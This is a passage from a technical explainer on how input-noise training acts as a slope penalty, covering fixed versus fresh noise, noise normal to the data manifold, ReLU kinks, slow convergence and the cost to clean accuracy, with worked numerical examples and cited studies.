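ΔL = 2‖∇f‖² + 2(f − t)Δf,

which turns it back into the earlier formula. The curvature of the loss therefore contains the squared slope of the function. The function f(z) = 3z has no curvature at all, but its loss (3z − t)² is a parabola with second derivative 18, or twice the squared slope.

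Classifiers usually train on a different loss. With two classes, let s be the network's score and p the probability that it assigns to the class with label t = 1. The logistic loss then gains

(σ²/2)[ p(1 − p)‖∇s‖² + (p − t)Δs ].

The slope penalty now has the weight p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99. Small noise therefore penalizes the classifier's slopes only weakly where p is already close to 0 or 1.

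### Noise of unequal size

Noise need not be equal in all directions. Let Σ be its covariance matrix, which lists the variance of each noise coordinate and the covariance of each pair. The derivation is the same except that the average of ε_i ε_j is now Σ_ij, and the slope penalty becomes

∇fᵀ Σ ∇f.

If the noise is independent across coordinates, the slope term is the sum over coordinates of the squared slope times the noise variance. The other term becomes (f − t) times the trace of ΣH, the sum of that matrix's diagonal entries. If the noise never moves the input in some direction, that direction adds nothing to either term, so the noise does not penalise the slope in that direction.

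The bank's disguised classifier had slopes of 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. Independent noise on these two inputs gives a penalty of about 1.16 million times σ². If the noise instead raises taxes by 0.4 whenever it raises income by one unit, as the tax rule requires, the output changes by only 400.1 − 400 = 0.1 per unit of income. The penalty is then 0.01σ², and the huge slopes remain. This noise is tangential because it moves each applicant along the data manifold. *Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) proves more generally that, for a model that fits its labels, tangential noise penalises only the tangential part of the slope.

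Multiplying the inputs by random numbers can fail for the same reason. In *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking*, Kolomyaki, Liao and colleagues (2026) study noise that multiplies each coordinate by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation κ. A coordinate with value z_i then receives noise with variance κ²z_i², and a zero coordinate receives none. If y = 0 in all the clean data, it is still 0 after this noise, so the normal weights stay frozen. The same problem occurs with a pixel that is black (value 0) in every training image.

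The penalty can also be made unequal on purpose. In *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech*, Ballyk, Kwon and colleagues (2026) use magnetic recordings of the brain to train a decoder to recognise which digit a person is imagining. They separate out the contamination caused by eye movements and heartbeats, rescale it and add it to other recordings, so that Σ is large in the directions in which it disturbs the signal. On averages of ten recordings, this raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points over training on real data alone. All the recordings come from one person, and the experiment did not measure slopes.

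They also derive the penalty for any smooth loss and find that the second-derivative term is negligible if either the predictions are nearly correct or the decoder is close to linear in the directions of the noise. The second condition doesn't depend on how well the model fits, so it can hold from the start of training.

All these penalties pull slopes towards zero because the label stays the same when the input changes. *Noise & pattern* (2025) trains a network to restore damaged images and adds the same noise to the input and the target image. The penalty then pulls the matrix of slopes towards the identity matrix, so that a small change in the input produces the same change in the output.

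### When the noise is not small

For f(z) = z² at z = 1 with label 2, the approximation is excellent at σ = 0.1, but at σ = 1 it gives an expected loss of 3 when the true value is 6. The approximation can also be far too high. For f(z) = sin(10z) at z = 0 with label 0, the slope is 10, so the formula gives 100σ². At σ = 0.01 this is 0.01, which is nearly exact. At σ = 0.5 it is 25, while the true expected loss is 0.5 and could never exceed 1, because a sine stays between −1 and 1. The noise is small enough for the approximation only if the slope of f hardly changes over the distance that the noise moves the input.

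Rifai and colleagues carry the expansion one step further and find that noise also penalises squared second derivatives, with a weight proportional to σ⁴. Their coefficient is too small because they take the average of ε⁴ to be σ⁴, when for Gaussian noise it is 3σ⁴. For f(z) = z², for example, their coefficient gives a term of σ⁴ instead of the correct 3σ⁴.

An exact formula exists for noise of any size. Write F(z) for the average of f(z + ε) over the noise. Then

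expected loss = (F(z) − t)² + variance of f(z + ε).

Training with input noise penalizes the model both for missing the label on average over the noise and for varying around that average. The 1997 article *Noise Injection* connects Gaussian noise with the heat equation. Averaging a function over such noise blurs it just as heat flow evens out temperatures, and more noise corresponds to a longer time. The blurring also determines the best function overall, whose output is a weighted average of nearby labels, as Koistinen and Holmstrom showed in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training With Noise*.

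For Gaussian noise, the variance of the function's output is at most σ² times the average squared slope over the noisy inputs, by the Poincaré inequality. The effect of real noise therefore depends on the slopes throughout a neighbourhood of each training point. The simple penalty depends only on the slope at the point itself, so a function that is flat there but very steep right beside it would escape the penalty.

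### Kinks in ReLU networks

The derivation assumed that f has second derivatives. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces that meet at kinks, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and don't exist at the kinks. *TASTE* (2026), which uses the Laplacian to detect unfamiliar inputs, therefore omits it for ReLU networks that predict a number. In a ReLU classifier, all the curvature comes from the last step, which turns scores into probabilities.

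Taken literally, a Laplacian of zero would leave exactly the slope penalty, with no need for Bishop's argument. This is correct while the noise keeps the input on one flat piece. To see what happens beyond that, consider one neuron. Let a be the sum inside it on the clean input, and let s be the standard deviation that the noise gives this sum, which is σ times the length of the neuron's weights. The average output over Gaussian noise is

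a Φ(a/s) + s φ(a/s),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a given point. Kolomyaki and colleagues obtain this formula for their multiplicative noise, and it holds whenever the noise on the sum is Gaussian.

For a = −0.1 and s = 0.5, the neuron is inactive on the clean input. Its output and slope are both zero, so the Taylor expansion predicts that noise has no effect. But the noise switches the neuron on 42% of the time and raises its average output to 0.15. When the neuron is on, gradient descent can change its weights, which it couldn't do on the clean input.

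The averaged neuron is smooth, and its second derivative is a bell curve of area 1 centred on the kink. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) gives the general rule that averaging a ReLU over random shifts with probability density p produces a function whose second derivative at a is p(−a). A kink is curvature concentrated at one point, and the noise spreads it out. For a ReLU network, the second-derivative term therefore depends on how many kinks the noise crosses and how sharp they are.

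There is a little evidence that this weakens the equivalence in practice. Rifai and colleagues used networks with smooth neurons in their comparison. When they tried ReLU neurons instead, input noise seemed to help less than the explicit slope penalty.

### Noise with a mean other than zero

In every case so far, the first-order term disappeared because the noise had mean zero. Impulse noise, also known as salt-and-pepper noise, doesn't. With probability q, it replaces a pixel's value x_i, which lies between 0 and 1, by either 0 or 1 with equal chance. A white pixel can only get darker and a black pixel can only get lighter, so the average displacement is q(½ − x_i). Wiemann and colleagues, who alternate noisy and clean phases of training, show that the expected loss then gains the first-order term

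q (½ − x)·∇L,

where x is the list of all the pixel values. They call this a form of Jacobian regularisation, meaning a penalty on slopes. But the term has a sign. Depending on how ∇L points, it can be negative and reward a steeper slope. Their argument is that it can't exceed q times the length of ½ − x times the length of ∇L, but an upper limit on a term is not the term that training minimises. For squared loss, ∇L = 2(f − t)∇f, so the first-order term is zero at any training point that the model fits exactly, however steep f is there.

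The second-order term contains a true slope penalty. It weights the squared slope with respect to each pixel by that pixel's average squared displacement, q(½ − x_i + x_i²), which is q/2 for a black or white pixel and q/4 for a mid-grey one. Impulse noise therefore penalizes the slope at black pixels, which multiplicative noise does not. The expansion is only a rough guide, however, because a single replacement can move a pixel across its entire range. Wiemann and colleagues also leave out the terms for pairs of pixels, which are proportional to q², though they used values of q up to 0.65, at which q² isn't small.

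### How many draws the penalty needs

The formulas describe an average over the noise. If training draws new noise each time it uses an example (*fresh noise*), a long run approximates this average. If it draws noise once per example and keeps it (*fixed noise*), the noisy inputs form a finite dataset, and a large model may fit each of them separately. Bishop preferred the explicit penalty because training methods that use the whole dataset at once would have to process many copies of the data.

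Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, calculated what happens between these extremes. They study a random-feature model, a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights F are random and never change, so that training sets only the output weights w. Each example appears in ℓ noisy copies, all with the same label. As ℓ grows, the training and test errors approach those of a model that trains on clean inputs with a modified activation function (the function that each neuron applies to its sum) and the extra penalty

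½ wᵀ(αFᵀF + βI)w,

where I is the identity matrix and α and β depend on σ and the original activation function. This is a weighted ridge penalty, because it doesn't shrink all combinations of weights equally. The first part penalises ‖Fw‖², the squared slope of the linear part of the network's response. The second is an ordinary ridge penalty and accounts for the nonlinear part.

The penalty agrees with the Taylor derivation where both apply. With a linear activation function, α = σ² and β = 0, which leaves exactly the slope penalty. For ReLU neurons and small noise, α and β are both about σ²/4, and the sum is again σ² times the squared slope of f, averaged over the inputs. Unlike the Taylor derivation, Dhifallah and Lu's result also holds for large noise.

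In their simulations, 70 to 180 noisy copies per example were enough to come close to the limit. With fewer copies, the result depends on model size. The test error of such models tends to peak when they have just enough features to fit all their training data. With n examples and no noise, the peak is at n features. Training on ℓ noisy copies of each example moves it to about ℓn features, because the model must then fit ℓn examples. A model with more features than that can fit every copy exactly, so the noise no longer forces it to compromise between them.

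The calculation assumes that Gaussian variables with matching averages and correlations can replace the nonlinear features. This conjecture is unproved, though the simulations support it. The calculation also assumes Gaussian inputs that vary equally in every direction of the ambient space, so it doesn't cover data that doesn't vary in the normal directions.

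## Noise in the directions the data does not occupy

Normal noise, which perturbs y and leaves x and the label alone, gives the normal weights something to learn from. In the running example, the clean points (1, 0) and (2, 0) have labels 2 and 4, and clean training leaves w_y at 3. Suppose noise moves the points to (1, 0.1) and (2, −0.1). A linear model that fits both must satisfy

w_x + 0.1 w_y = 2

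2w_x − 0.1 w_y = 4,

and the only solution is w_x = 2 and w_y = 0. Two noisy examples are enough to remove the normal slope. They also leave the useful weight at 2, whereas isotropic noise with σ = 0.5 shrank it to 1.82.

The example is unusually favourable, because w_x = 2 already explains both labels. If the first label is 3 instead of 2, the best fit on clean data is w_x = 2.2, which predicts 0.8 too low at the first point and 0.4 too high at the second. On the noisy data the model can use y to close these gaps, and it fits both labels exactly with w_x = 2.33 and w_y = 6.67. The normal slope is now more than twice its initial value, because the noise happened to be positive where the label was above the clean fit and negative where it was below. With noise ten times smaller, w_y would be 66.7.

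### Fixed noise

Coincidences of this kind average out as the number of examples N grows. Suppose the noise is fixed, so that each example keeps the one draw it received. Let e_i be the residual of example i, the part of its label that the best linear function of x leaves unexplained, and let s be the standard deviation of these residuals. Over many examples x and the noise are almost uncorrelated, so the noise barely changes the fit in x. The loss is then lowest where the average of (w_y y_i − e_i) y_i is zero, which gives

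w_y = (average of e_i y_i) / (average of y_i²).

The denominator is close to σ². The numerator averages N independent terms, each with mean zero and standard deviation sσ, so its typical size is sσ/√N. Dividing one by the other,

typical size of w_y = s / (σ√N).

With s = 1 and σ = 0.1, the normal slope is about 1 for 100 examples and about 0.1 for 10,000.

He and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for any number of tangential and normal directions. If N is large enough, the length of w_y is at most C/(σ√N) with high probability, where C depends on the target function and on the distributions of the data and the noise. They also show that only the nonlinear part of the target matters, because if the target is a linear function plus a remainder of size at most δ, the bound is proportional to δ.

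We can check the formula against one of their simulations, in which the target is x + 0.1 sin(πx), σ = 0.1 and N = 10,000. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, as in their other simulations, then s is about 0.044 and the formula gives a typical w_y of 0.0044. The simulation gave 0.0066, an ordinary deviation for a random quantity. Deep linear networks follow the same law, since they still compute a linear function of the input. He and colleagues confirmed this for networks with two, four and six layers and noise from σ = 1 down to 1/32.

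Because σ is in the denominator, a little noise can be worse than none. Clean training leaves the normal slope at its initial value w₀, and fixed noise typically improves on that only if

N > (s / (σw₀))².

For w₀ = 3 and s = 1, this takes about 11 examples at σ = 0.1 and about 1,100 at σ = 0.01. As σ shrinks, N must rise in proportion to 1/σ² to keep the slope from growing, and faster than that to make the slope vanish.

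The steep slope does no harm within the range of the training noise, because a displacement of length σ changes the output by about s/√N, however small σ is. It becomes a problem when a test input is displaced farther than that. With s = 1 and N = 10,000, a displacement of 0.5 changes the output by about 0.5 if the training noise had σ = 0.01, but by only 0.01 if it had σ = 0.5. The noise should therefore be at least as large as the disturbances expected in use.

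High codimension makes fixed noise more demanding. Every normal coordinate picks up its own accidental weight, so the length of the whole vector w_y is about

(s/σ) √((D − d)/N).

For the heart pictures, with 4,092 normal directions, s = 1 and σ = 0.1, bringing this length down to 1 takes roughly 410,000 examples. The usual random initialisation already starts it near 1, so with fewer examples a fully trained linear model would be less stable than one trained without noise. The estimate also assumes that N is much larger than D. For Gaussian noise, a more exact calculation replaces N by N − D − 1, so the slope grows without limit as the number of examples falls towards the number of input coordinates.

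Extra noisy copies can replace extra data here. If each example appears ℓ times with the same label but independent noise, the numerator averages ℓN independent draws, and the typical slope falls to s/(σ√(ℓN)). With 100 examples and σ = 0.1, using 100 noisy copies of each example reduces the typical slope from 1 to 0.1.

### Fresh noise

Fresh noise takes the number of copies to its limit. Because every draw is new, the noise has no lasting correlation with the residuals, and the expected loss, again with the factor of one half, is

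½ [ average of (w_x·x − label)² + σ²‖w_y‖² ].

Its minimum is at w_y = 0 for any positive σ, any number of examples and any residual.

Hagiwara (2022), in *On gradient descent training under data augmentation with on-line noisy copies*, traces the difference to how the noise and the weights depend on each other. He studies linear regression on a clean dataset plus K noisy copies of it. If each pass through the data uses new copies, the noise is independent of the current weights. The average update then equals that of ridge regression with a penalty of

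K/(K + 1) · σ²‖w‖²,

where the fraction appears because the clean copy carries no noise. With fixed copies the weights depend on the noise from the first step onwards, and the derivation fails.

Hagiwara ran a simulation with 20 examples and 15 inputs, only two of which affected the label. The training curve for fresh noise almost coincided with the ridge curve. The curve for fixed noise followed the ridge curve early on but departed from it later, as the weights adapted to the particular noise draws. With 100 inputs, fresh noise still matched ridge regression, but fixed noise did not when the clean and noisy examples together numbered fewer than the weights, because the model overfitted the noise. His clean inputs vary in every direction, but the independence argument applies equally in directions where the clean data doesn't vary.

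With fresh noise and a constant learning rate, w_y keeps fluctuating around zero, because each step responds to the coincidences in its own batch. For a learning rate η and batches of B examples, the standard deviation of w_y is eventually about s√(η/(2B)), which is 0.01 for s = 1, η = 0.01 and B = 50. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training removes most of this fluctuation.

### Slow convergence

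The larger cost of fresh noise is time. The slope of the expected loss in w_y is σ²w_y, so gradient descent with small steps gives

w_y(t) = w_y(0) · e^(−σ²t),

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. A tenfold fall takes t = 2.3/σ². At a learning rate of 0.01, this is 23,000 steps for σ = 0.1 and 2.3 million for σ = 0.01. In the running example, by comparison, the error in w_x falls tenfold in 92 steps. A training curve would look finished long before the normal slope had changed much.

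Depth does not remove the dependence on σ². For a linear network with L layers and many examples, He and colleagues show that the normal weights approach their final values at a rate of about

‖w‖^(2 − 2/L) σ²,

where w is the vector of final weights. With one layer this is σ² again. One of their networks had six layers, three tangential and two normal inputs, noise of σ = 0.05 and an initial learning rate of 0.0025. By this formula, a tenfold approach takes about 43,000 steps in the normal directions at that learning rate, against some 320 in the slowest tangential direction. In a separate simulation, they measured how long each weight took to come within one millionth of its final value, and for the normal weight the time grew as 1/σ².

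Deep linear networks can also stall before this slow phase begins. In a ten-layer example, the tangential weight started at −2 and had to become positive. On the way, the weights stayed close to zero, where gradients are tiny, for about 60,000 iterations. The tangential weight then converged quickly, while the normal weight took another long period to converge.

He and colleagues suggest that small random batches might help. In a small batch, x and the noise are noticeably correlated by chance, which allows the slowest rate to be of order σ instead of σ². But order σ is only an upper limit. For a single linear layer, the slowest rate in any batch is at most σ² times that batch's average squared noise (measured in units of σ), so the rate cannot improve to order σ there. When He and colleagues trained the six-layer network on batches of 50 from a set of 4,000 examples, the normal weights still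 converged slowly.

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, derive the same kind of delay for classifiers. They treat directions of low but non-zero variance as off the manifold. The steepest direction of the loss limits the learning rate, and the loss is steepest where the data varies most. The number of steps needed in the low-variance directions therefore grows with

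(σ_∥/σ_⊥)²,

where σ_∥ and σ_⊥ are the standard deviations of the data along and off the manifold. If σ_⊥ is a hundredth of σ_∥, training takes about 10,000 times as many steps there. Their proofs cover logistic regression and linear networks with two layers. They use the result to explain why training on adversarial examples works, since such examples widen the data in the directions where it was thin. Normal noise does the same, and noise ten times larger cuts the delay a hundredfold.

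Their own remedy is a second-order optimiser, which divides the step in each direction by the curvature of the loss there. They trained convolutional networks on clean MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. The training loss was near zero after about ten passes through the data, but accuracy under attack kept rising for up to 1,000 passes, and rose faster with the second-order method. On MNIST it reached about 80% against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Slow convergence off the manifold would produce this continued rise. However, their attack follows the gradient of the loss and can stall when long training has made that gradient almost vanish, so the figures may overstate the robustness. Networks with batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the signals between layers, showed no improvement.

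### When to stop training

With fixed noise, slow convergence can be an advantage. The normal weight then moves from its initial value w₀ towards a final value w*, whose size is about s/(σ√N):

w_y(t) = w* + (w₀ − w*) e^(−σ²t).

For s = 1, σ = 0.01 and N = 100, w* is about 10, which is far worse than most initial values. But by t = 10, long after typical tangential weights have settled, w_y has moved only 0.1% of the way to w*. If it started near zero, it is about 0.01 at that point, so stopping training then avoids almost all of the harm.

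The opposite case is σ = 0.1 and N = 1,000,000, where w* is only about 0.01. A weight that starts at 3 is still at 2.7 when t = 10, so stopping then would lose nearly all of the benefit. He and colleagues suggest stopping early when σ√N is far below 1 and the target is strongly nonlinear, and advise against it when σ√N is far above 1 and the nonlinear part is small.

A second-order optimiser removes this choice. For a linear model with squared loss, one full Newton step, the standard second-order update, reaches the minimum. That minimum is w_y = 0 with fresh noise and a good estimate of the expected loss, but with small fixed noise and little data it is the steep slope that early stopping would have avoided.

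### ReLU networks need more data

He and colleagues repeated their sine-wave experiment on ReLU networks, which has two normal inputs, with fixed normal noise in the training data. All the normal weights in the first layer started at 1. They then varied the codimension from 1 to 10 and used networks with two, four and six layers, where two layers means one hidden layer. Their summary of the results is

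squared stability error ∝ 1 / (σ² N^β).

The dependence on σ is the same as in the linear model, where the squared error is proportional to 1/(σ²N), but the exponent of N differs. The fitted values of β lie between 0.33 and 0.46, compared with 1 in the linear model. They average 0.37 for two layers, 0.40 for four and 0.43 for six, with no clear trend in the codimension.

Cutting the squared stability error tenfold takes ten times as much data for a linear model and about 316 times as much for a ReLU network at β = 0.4.

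He and colleagues don't explain the lower exponent. One likely reason is that each slope in a ReLU network depends on fewer examples. A linear model has a single slope in each normal direction, and every example contributes to it, but a ReLU network can have a different slope in each region of the input space.

The training schedule may also affect the fitted exponent. The networks with two normal inputs trained for 100 passes through the data, so a larger dataset also meant more gradient steps. With 5,000 examples and σ = 0.1, a linear model trained for the same number of steps with the same falling learning rate would still have a normal weight of about 60% of its initial value. If ReLU networks converge as slowly, part of the gain from more data came from longer training.

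In their conclusion, He and colleagues write that the amount of data needed seems independent of the codimension. Their fits support the narrower claim that the exponent doesn't depend on the codimension. The size of the error can still differ greatly between two codimensions with the same exponent. In the linear model, for example, the squared length of w_y is proportional to the codimension, although β is always 1. A test with at most ten normal directions also provides little evidence about images with thousands.

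### A loss on a tube

For small σ, the covariance-weighted penalty already describes the effect of normal noise, since it penalizes only the normal slopes. He and colleagues also give a description that covers curved manifolds and doesn't require the noise to be small relative to the bends of f. They move a point x on the data manifold in a random normal direction by a random distance of at most σ. Here σ is a maximum distance, which must be smaller than the manifold's reach. The nearest point on the manifold to the new input z is then still x, so keeping the label g(x) amounts to giving z the label ḡ(z), the value of the constant normal extension.

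The inputs that this noise can produce form a *tube*, the set of all points within σ of the manifold. For a sheet of paper, the tube is a slab of thickness 2σ with the sheet in the middle. The noisy training loss is a sample average that estimates

½ ∫ |f(z) − ḡ(z)|² ρ(z) dz,

where the integral runs over the tube and ρ is the probability density of the noisy inputs. The only continuous function with zero loss on the tube is ḡ, which is flat in every normal direction. Normal noise thus supplies a target off the manifold, which weight decay does not, though the target is right only where the constant normal extension is.

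This description also explains why N matters. Noise that is drawn once and then fixed gives the network N training points in the tube, and a flexible network can fit those points and still vary between them. Drawing fresh noise during training keeps adding points, though always around the same clean examples.

How the noise fills the tube depends on its distribution. In the construction of He and colleagues, the distance from the manifold is uniform, so half of the noisy inputs lie within σ/2 of it. When the codimension D − d is high, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per coordinate almost always has a length close to σ√(D − d). For the heart pictures at σ = 0.1, this length is 6.4 and varies by only about 0.07, so the noisy images lie in a thin shell around the manifold, with practically none at a distance of 1 or 2. Including clean examples, as Hagiwara does, also sets the output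 at the centre of the tube, but the network still has to interpolate between the centre and the shell.

### Beyond the tube

Outside the tube there is again no target. A linear model continues with the same slope, so its stability error keeps growing in proportion to the distance. A ReLU network can be flat inside the tube and steep outside it. For example, if the training noise never moves y beyond 0.5, a neuron that computes max(0, y − 1) is inactive on every noisy input. Its output and its gradient are both zero, so training without weight decay never changes it, and it still outputs 9 at y = 10.

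A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so its output must eventually become linear along any ray from the origin. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) observes that this happens almost immediately outside the range of the training data, and proves for networks with one hidden layer that the output quickly approaches a straight line. The constant normal extension is one such line, with slope zero, but nothing outside the tube forces the output to have that slope. Smooth activation functions don't solve this problem. In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), the output of a network with GELU neurons, a smooth relative of ReLU neurons, diverged on both sides of the training data, even though a single GELU neuron flattens out on one side and rises only on the other.

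In high codimension, the tube is also much narrower than the length of the noise suggests. At σ = 0.1, Gaussian noise on the heart pictures has a length of 6.4, but its component along any fixed direction is typically 0.1 and almost never more than 0.4. An adversary who moves an image by 1 along a single direction moves it ten standard deviations, farther than random noise will in practice ever move it in that direction.

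### Directions without noise

Adding noise trains the normal weights only along the directions in which the noise moves the data. The noise enlarges the space that the inputs span, but in any direction perpendicular to that larger space, the first-layer weights do not change during training, just as on clean data.

Fixed noise can leave much of the space unspanned even if it is Gaussian in every normal direction, because N inputs span at most N dimensions. A thousand noisy heart pictures span at most 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions. A random initial weight vector has about three quarters of its squared length in the other 3,096, and training without weight decay never changes that part. Fresh noise spans every normal direction after enough draws.

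Some methods deliberately avoid the normal directions. Jacobsen and colleagues project Gaussian noise onto the tangential directions, or generate it by taking small random steps along a curved manifold, to improve generalisation on the manifold. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) estimates how the data varies around each image from its nearest neighbours and gives the noise a variance of σ²λ along each principal direction, where λ is the variance of the neighbours in that direction. The paper uses this noise to certify that a classifier's answer stays the same under realistic changes to an image. Staying near the manifold makes sense for that purpose, but the same noise would do almost nothing for stability off the manifold if it were used in training. In a linear model it would shrink each slope at the rate σ²λ, so a tenfold reduction would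 take a million times as long in a direction where λ is one millionth as in one where λ is 1.

Noise can be confined to the normal directions only if those directions are known. For real images nobody knows them exactly, so people usually add isotropic noise, which covers every direction. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) examines whether this noise still flattens a classifier mainly off the manifold. It divides the squared change in output under the normal part of the noise by the squared change under all of it. For small noise, this ratio equals the share of the squared slope that lies in the normal directions. In the running example with w_x = 2, the share is 69% when w_y = 3 and 2% when w_y = 0.3.

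In experiments by Srinivas and colleagues, image classifiers trained with isotropic noise were more stable off the estimated manifold than along it. Their explanation, which agrees with the linear model, is that the noise penalises all slopes equally, but fitting the labels counteracts this penalty only for the tangential slopes, so the normal slopes shrink more.

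## The cost to accuracy on clean data

When the directions normal to the data manifold are unknown, the noise has to be isotropic, so part of it runs along the manifold. On flat data, the noise moves the clean input (x, 0) to (x + ε_x, ε_y), but the label stays g(x). The correct label at the new point is g(x + ε_x), so for small noise the label is wrong by about the slope of g times ε_x. If the slope is 2 and the noise increases x by 0.1, the label is 0.2 too low. The normal part of the noise, ε_y, causes no such error.

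If the noise is drawn once and reused, a large network can fit every noisy example exactly, including the errors the noise introduces. Where the target function has a slope of 2 and the noise has σ = 0.1, the network is then typically wrong by about 0.2 near its training points. If the noise is redrawn each time an example is used, positive and negative errors occur at the same inputs and mostly cancel.

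### The best function under fresh noise

What remains after this cancellation has an exact formula. Many clean inputs with different labels can produce the same noisy input (x̃, ỹ), and squared loss favours the average of their labels. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best function is therefore

f*(x̃, ỹ) = average of g(X), given that X + ε_x = x̃,

where X is a random clean input. This holds for noise of any size. The right-hand side doesn't contain ỹ, because the normal noise reveals nothing about X. The best function is thus exactly flat in the normal directions, and the whole cost of the noise lies along the manifold.

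For one tangential coordinate, with p the density of the clean data and φ the bell curve,

f*(x̃) = ∫ g(x) p(x) φ((x̃ − x)/σ) dx / ∫ p(x) φ((x̃ − x)/σ) dx.

For a finite training set, the integrals become sums over the examples, and the best function is the weighted average of nearby labels that Koistinen and Holmstrom described. Suppose the inputs 0 and 1 have labels 0 and 1. With σ = 0.1, the best function returns almost exactly 0 at x̃ = 0.4, because a noisy input there almost certainly came from 0. With σ = 0.5, it returns a sensible 0.40 there, but it also returns 0.12 at x̃ = 0, where the label is 0. Noise much smaller than the gaps between examples therefore produces something close to a step function, while larger noise moves the function away from the labels at the training inputs.

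### Shallower slopes and lost detail

For small σ and plenty of data, expanding the two integrals gives

f* ≈ g + σ² [ ½ g″ + g′ p′/p ].

The term with g″ lowers the function's peaks and raises its valleys. The term with p′/p appears because a noisy input is more likely to have come from the side where data is denser, so the function's value shifts toward the labels there. Both terms are of order σ², although the errors in individual labels are of order σ.

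If the data follows a bell curve around zero with variance v, the denser side is always the one nearer zero. For a linear target g(x) = ax, the exact result is

f*(x̃) = v/(v + σ²) · a x̃.

With v = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the slope falls by 9%. If the data is spread evenly over an interval, p′ is zero inside it, and a flexible model keeps almost the full slope except near the ends. A linear model has only one slope for the whole range, so that slope is multiplied by v/(v + σ²) whatever the distribution.

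Fine detail suffers more. Let g(x) = sin(kx), with x spread evenly over a whole number of periods and noise that wraps around at the ends. The clean input is x̃ − ε, and

sin(k(x̃ − ε)) = sin(kx̃) cos(kε) − cos(kx̃) sin(kε).

Over Gaussian noise, sin(kε) averages to zero and cos(kε) to exp(−k²σ²/2), so

f*(x̃) = exp(−k²σ²/2) sin(kx̃).

At σ = 0.3, a wave with k = 1 keeps 96% of its height, one with k = 3 keeps 67%, and one with k = 10 keeps about 1%. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) derives a related result for neural networks, where injected Gaussian noise penalizes high-frequency content.

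The blurred function f* is a poor choice only for clean inputs. If inputs at test time carry the same noise as those in training, f* has the lowest possible squared error. In the linear example with a = 1, v = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the expected squared error on noisy inputs is 0.100 with the original slope and 0.091 with the shallower one.

### When noise lowers the clean error

So far the labels contained no randomness of their own. When they do, a model fitted to few examples picks up some of it, and shrinking the slope also shrinks this random error. Take a true slope of 1, data of variance 1, and labels with a random part of variance 1. A linear model trained on N examples with fresh noise then has an expected squared slope error of about

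(σ²/(1 + σ²))² + (1/N)/(1 + σ²)².

The first term is the square of the bias, the systematic error from shrinking the slope. The second is the variance, which measures how much the slope depends on the particular training set.

| Examples | No noise | σ² = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

With ten examples the noise reduces the error slightly, but with a thousand it multiplies the error by nine. The noise must also be redrawn each time an example is used. By the same approximation, a single fixed draw per example raises the error at N = 10 to about 0.107, because the random displacements add their own error to the slope.

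For a true slope a and labels whose random part has standard deviation s, the clean error is lowest at

σ² = s²/(N a²).

In the example, the best noise variance σ² is 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. That is 0.1 for ten examples and 0.001 for a thousand. With a thousand examples, this lowers the error by only 0.1%.

The normal weights have no effect on clean inputs, so testing on clean data doesn't measure stability, and the σ that gives the best clean accuracy may be far too small. Under the law for fixed noise, the typical normal slope is s/(σ√N), which equals |a| at this σ. The model would then be as sensitive to a step off the manifold as to one along it, however much data it had. Fresh noise would eventually remove the normal slope, but at σ² = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01, each tenfold reduction takes 230,000 steps.

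Kolomvaki and colleagues found a similar pattern with their multiplicative noise when they trained a network with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. A noise strength of κ ≈ 0.2 raised the network's accuracy on clean test images, and stronger noise steadily lowered it.

### Several directions at once

Real data has many tangential directions, with different variances and different slopes, and a single σ must serve them all. Since fresh noise in a linear model is ridge regression, results on the best ridge penalty carry over. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, derive a condition for the penalty that minimises the expected error. In terms of input noise, it becomes

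σ² = s² / (N × weighted average of the squared true slopes),

where a direction with data variance v has a weight proportional to v²/(v + σ²)³. This weight is largest at v = 2σ², for directions in which the data varies only slightly more than the noise. If the label depends strongly on such directions, the best noise level is low. Because σ also appears in the weights, Timmermans and Alvarez solve the condition by repeated substitution, which they prove converges when the labels are not too random.

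If the labels contain no randomness, the condition gives σ = 0. With more input coordinates than examples, the best penalty can be negative, according to earlier work that Timmermans and Alvarez cite. Noise can't have a negative variance, so in such cases it is probably best to add none.

In *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022) extend the analysis to other random changes to the input. They prove error bounds for linear models, whether there are fewer or more coordinates than examples. In their theory, such changes reduce variance but can add bias, and the added bias is most harmful for regression with more coordinates than examples.

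Random masking, an alternative to Gaussian noise, sets each coordinate to zero with probability β and scales up the rest to keep the average unchanged. The variance of the noise this adds to a coordinate is proportional to the coordinate's own variance. With plenty of data and uncorrelated coordinates, masking therefore shrinks every slope by the same factor, 1 − β. Gaussian noise with variance σ² shrinks the slope of a coordinate with variance v by v/(v + σ²), so it has little effect on the slopes of the coordinates that vary most. In simulations where the variance declined from one coordinate to the next, well-tuned Gaussian noise gave a lower error than masking. But for regression it needed careful tuning, while masking performed similarly over a wide range of β.

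Shrinkage matters less for classification. A linear classifier uses only the sign of its output, so halving every slope does not change its predictions. Consistent with this, Lin and colleagues find that classification tolerates a wider range of noise levels than regression.

Noise can still turn the decision boundary if it shrinks some slopes more than others. Suppose two independent Gaussian coordinates have variances of 1 and 0.1, and both have a true slope of 1. Noise with σ² = 0.1 reduces the slopes to 0.91 and 0.5, and the resulting classifier misclassifies 4.3% of clean inputs.

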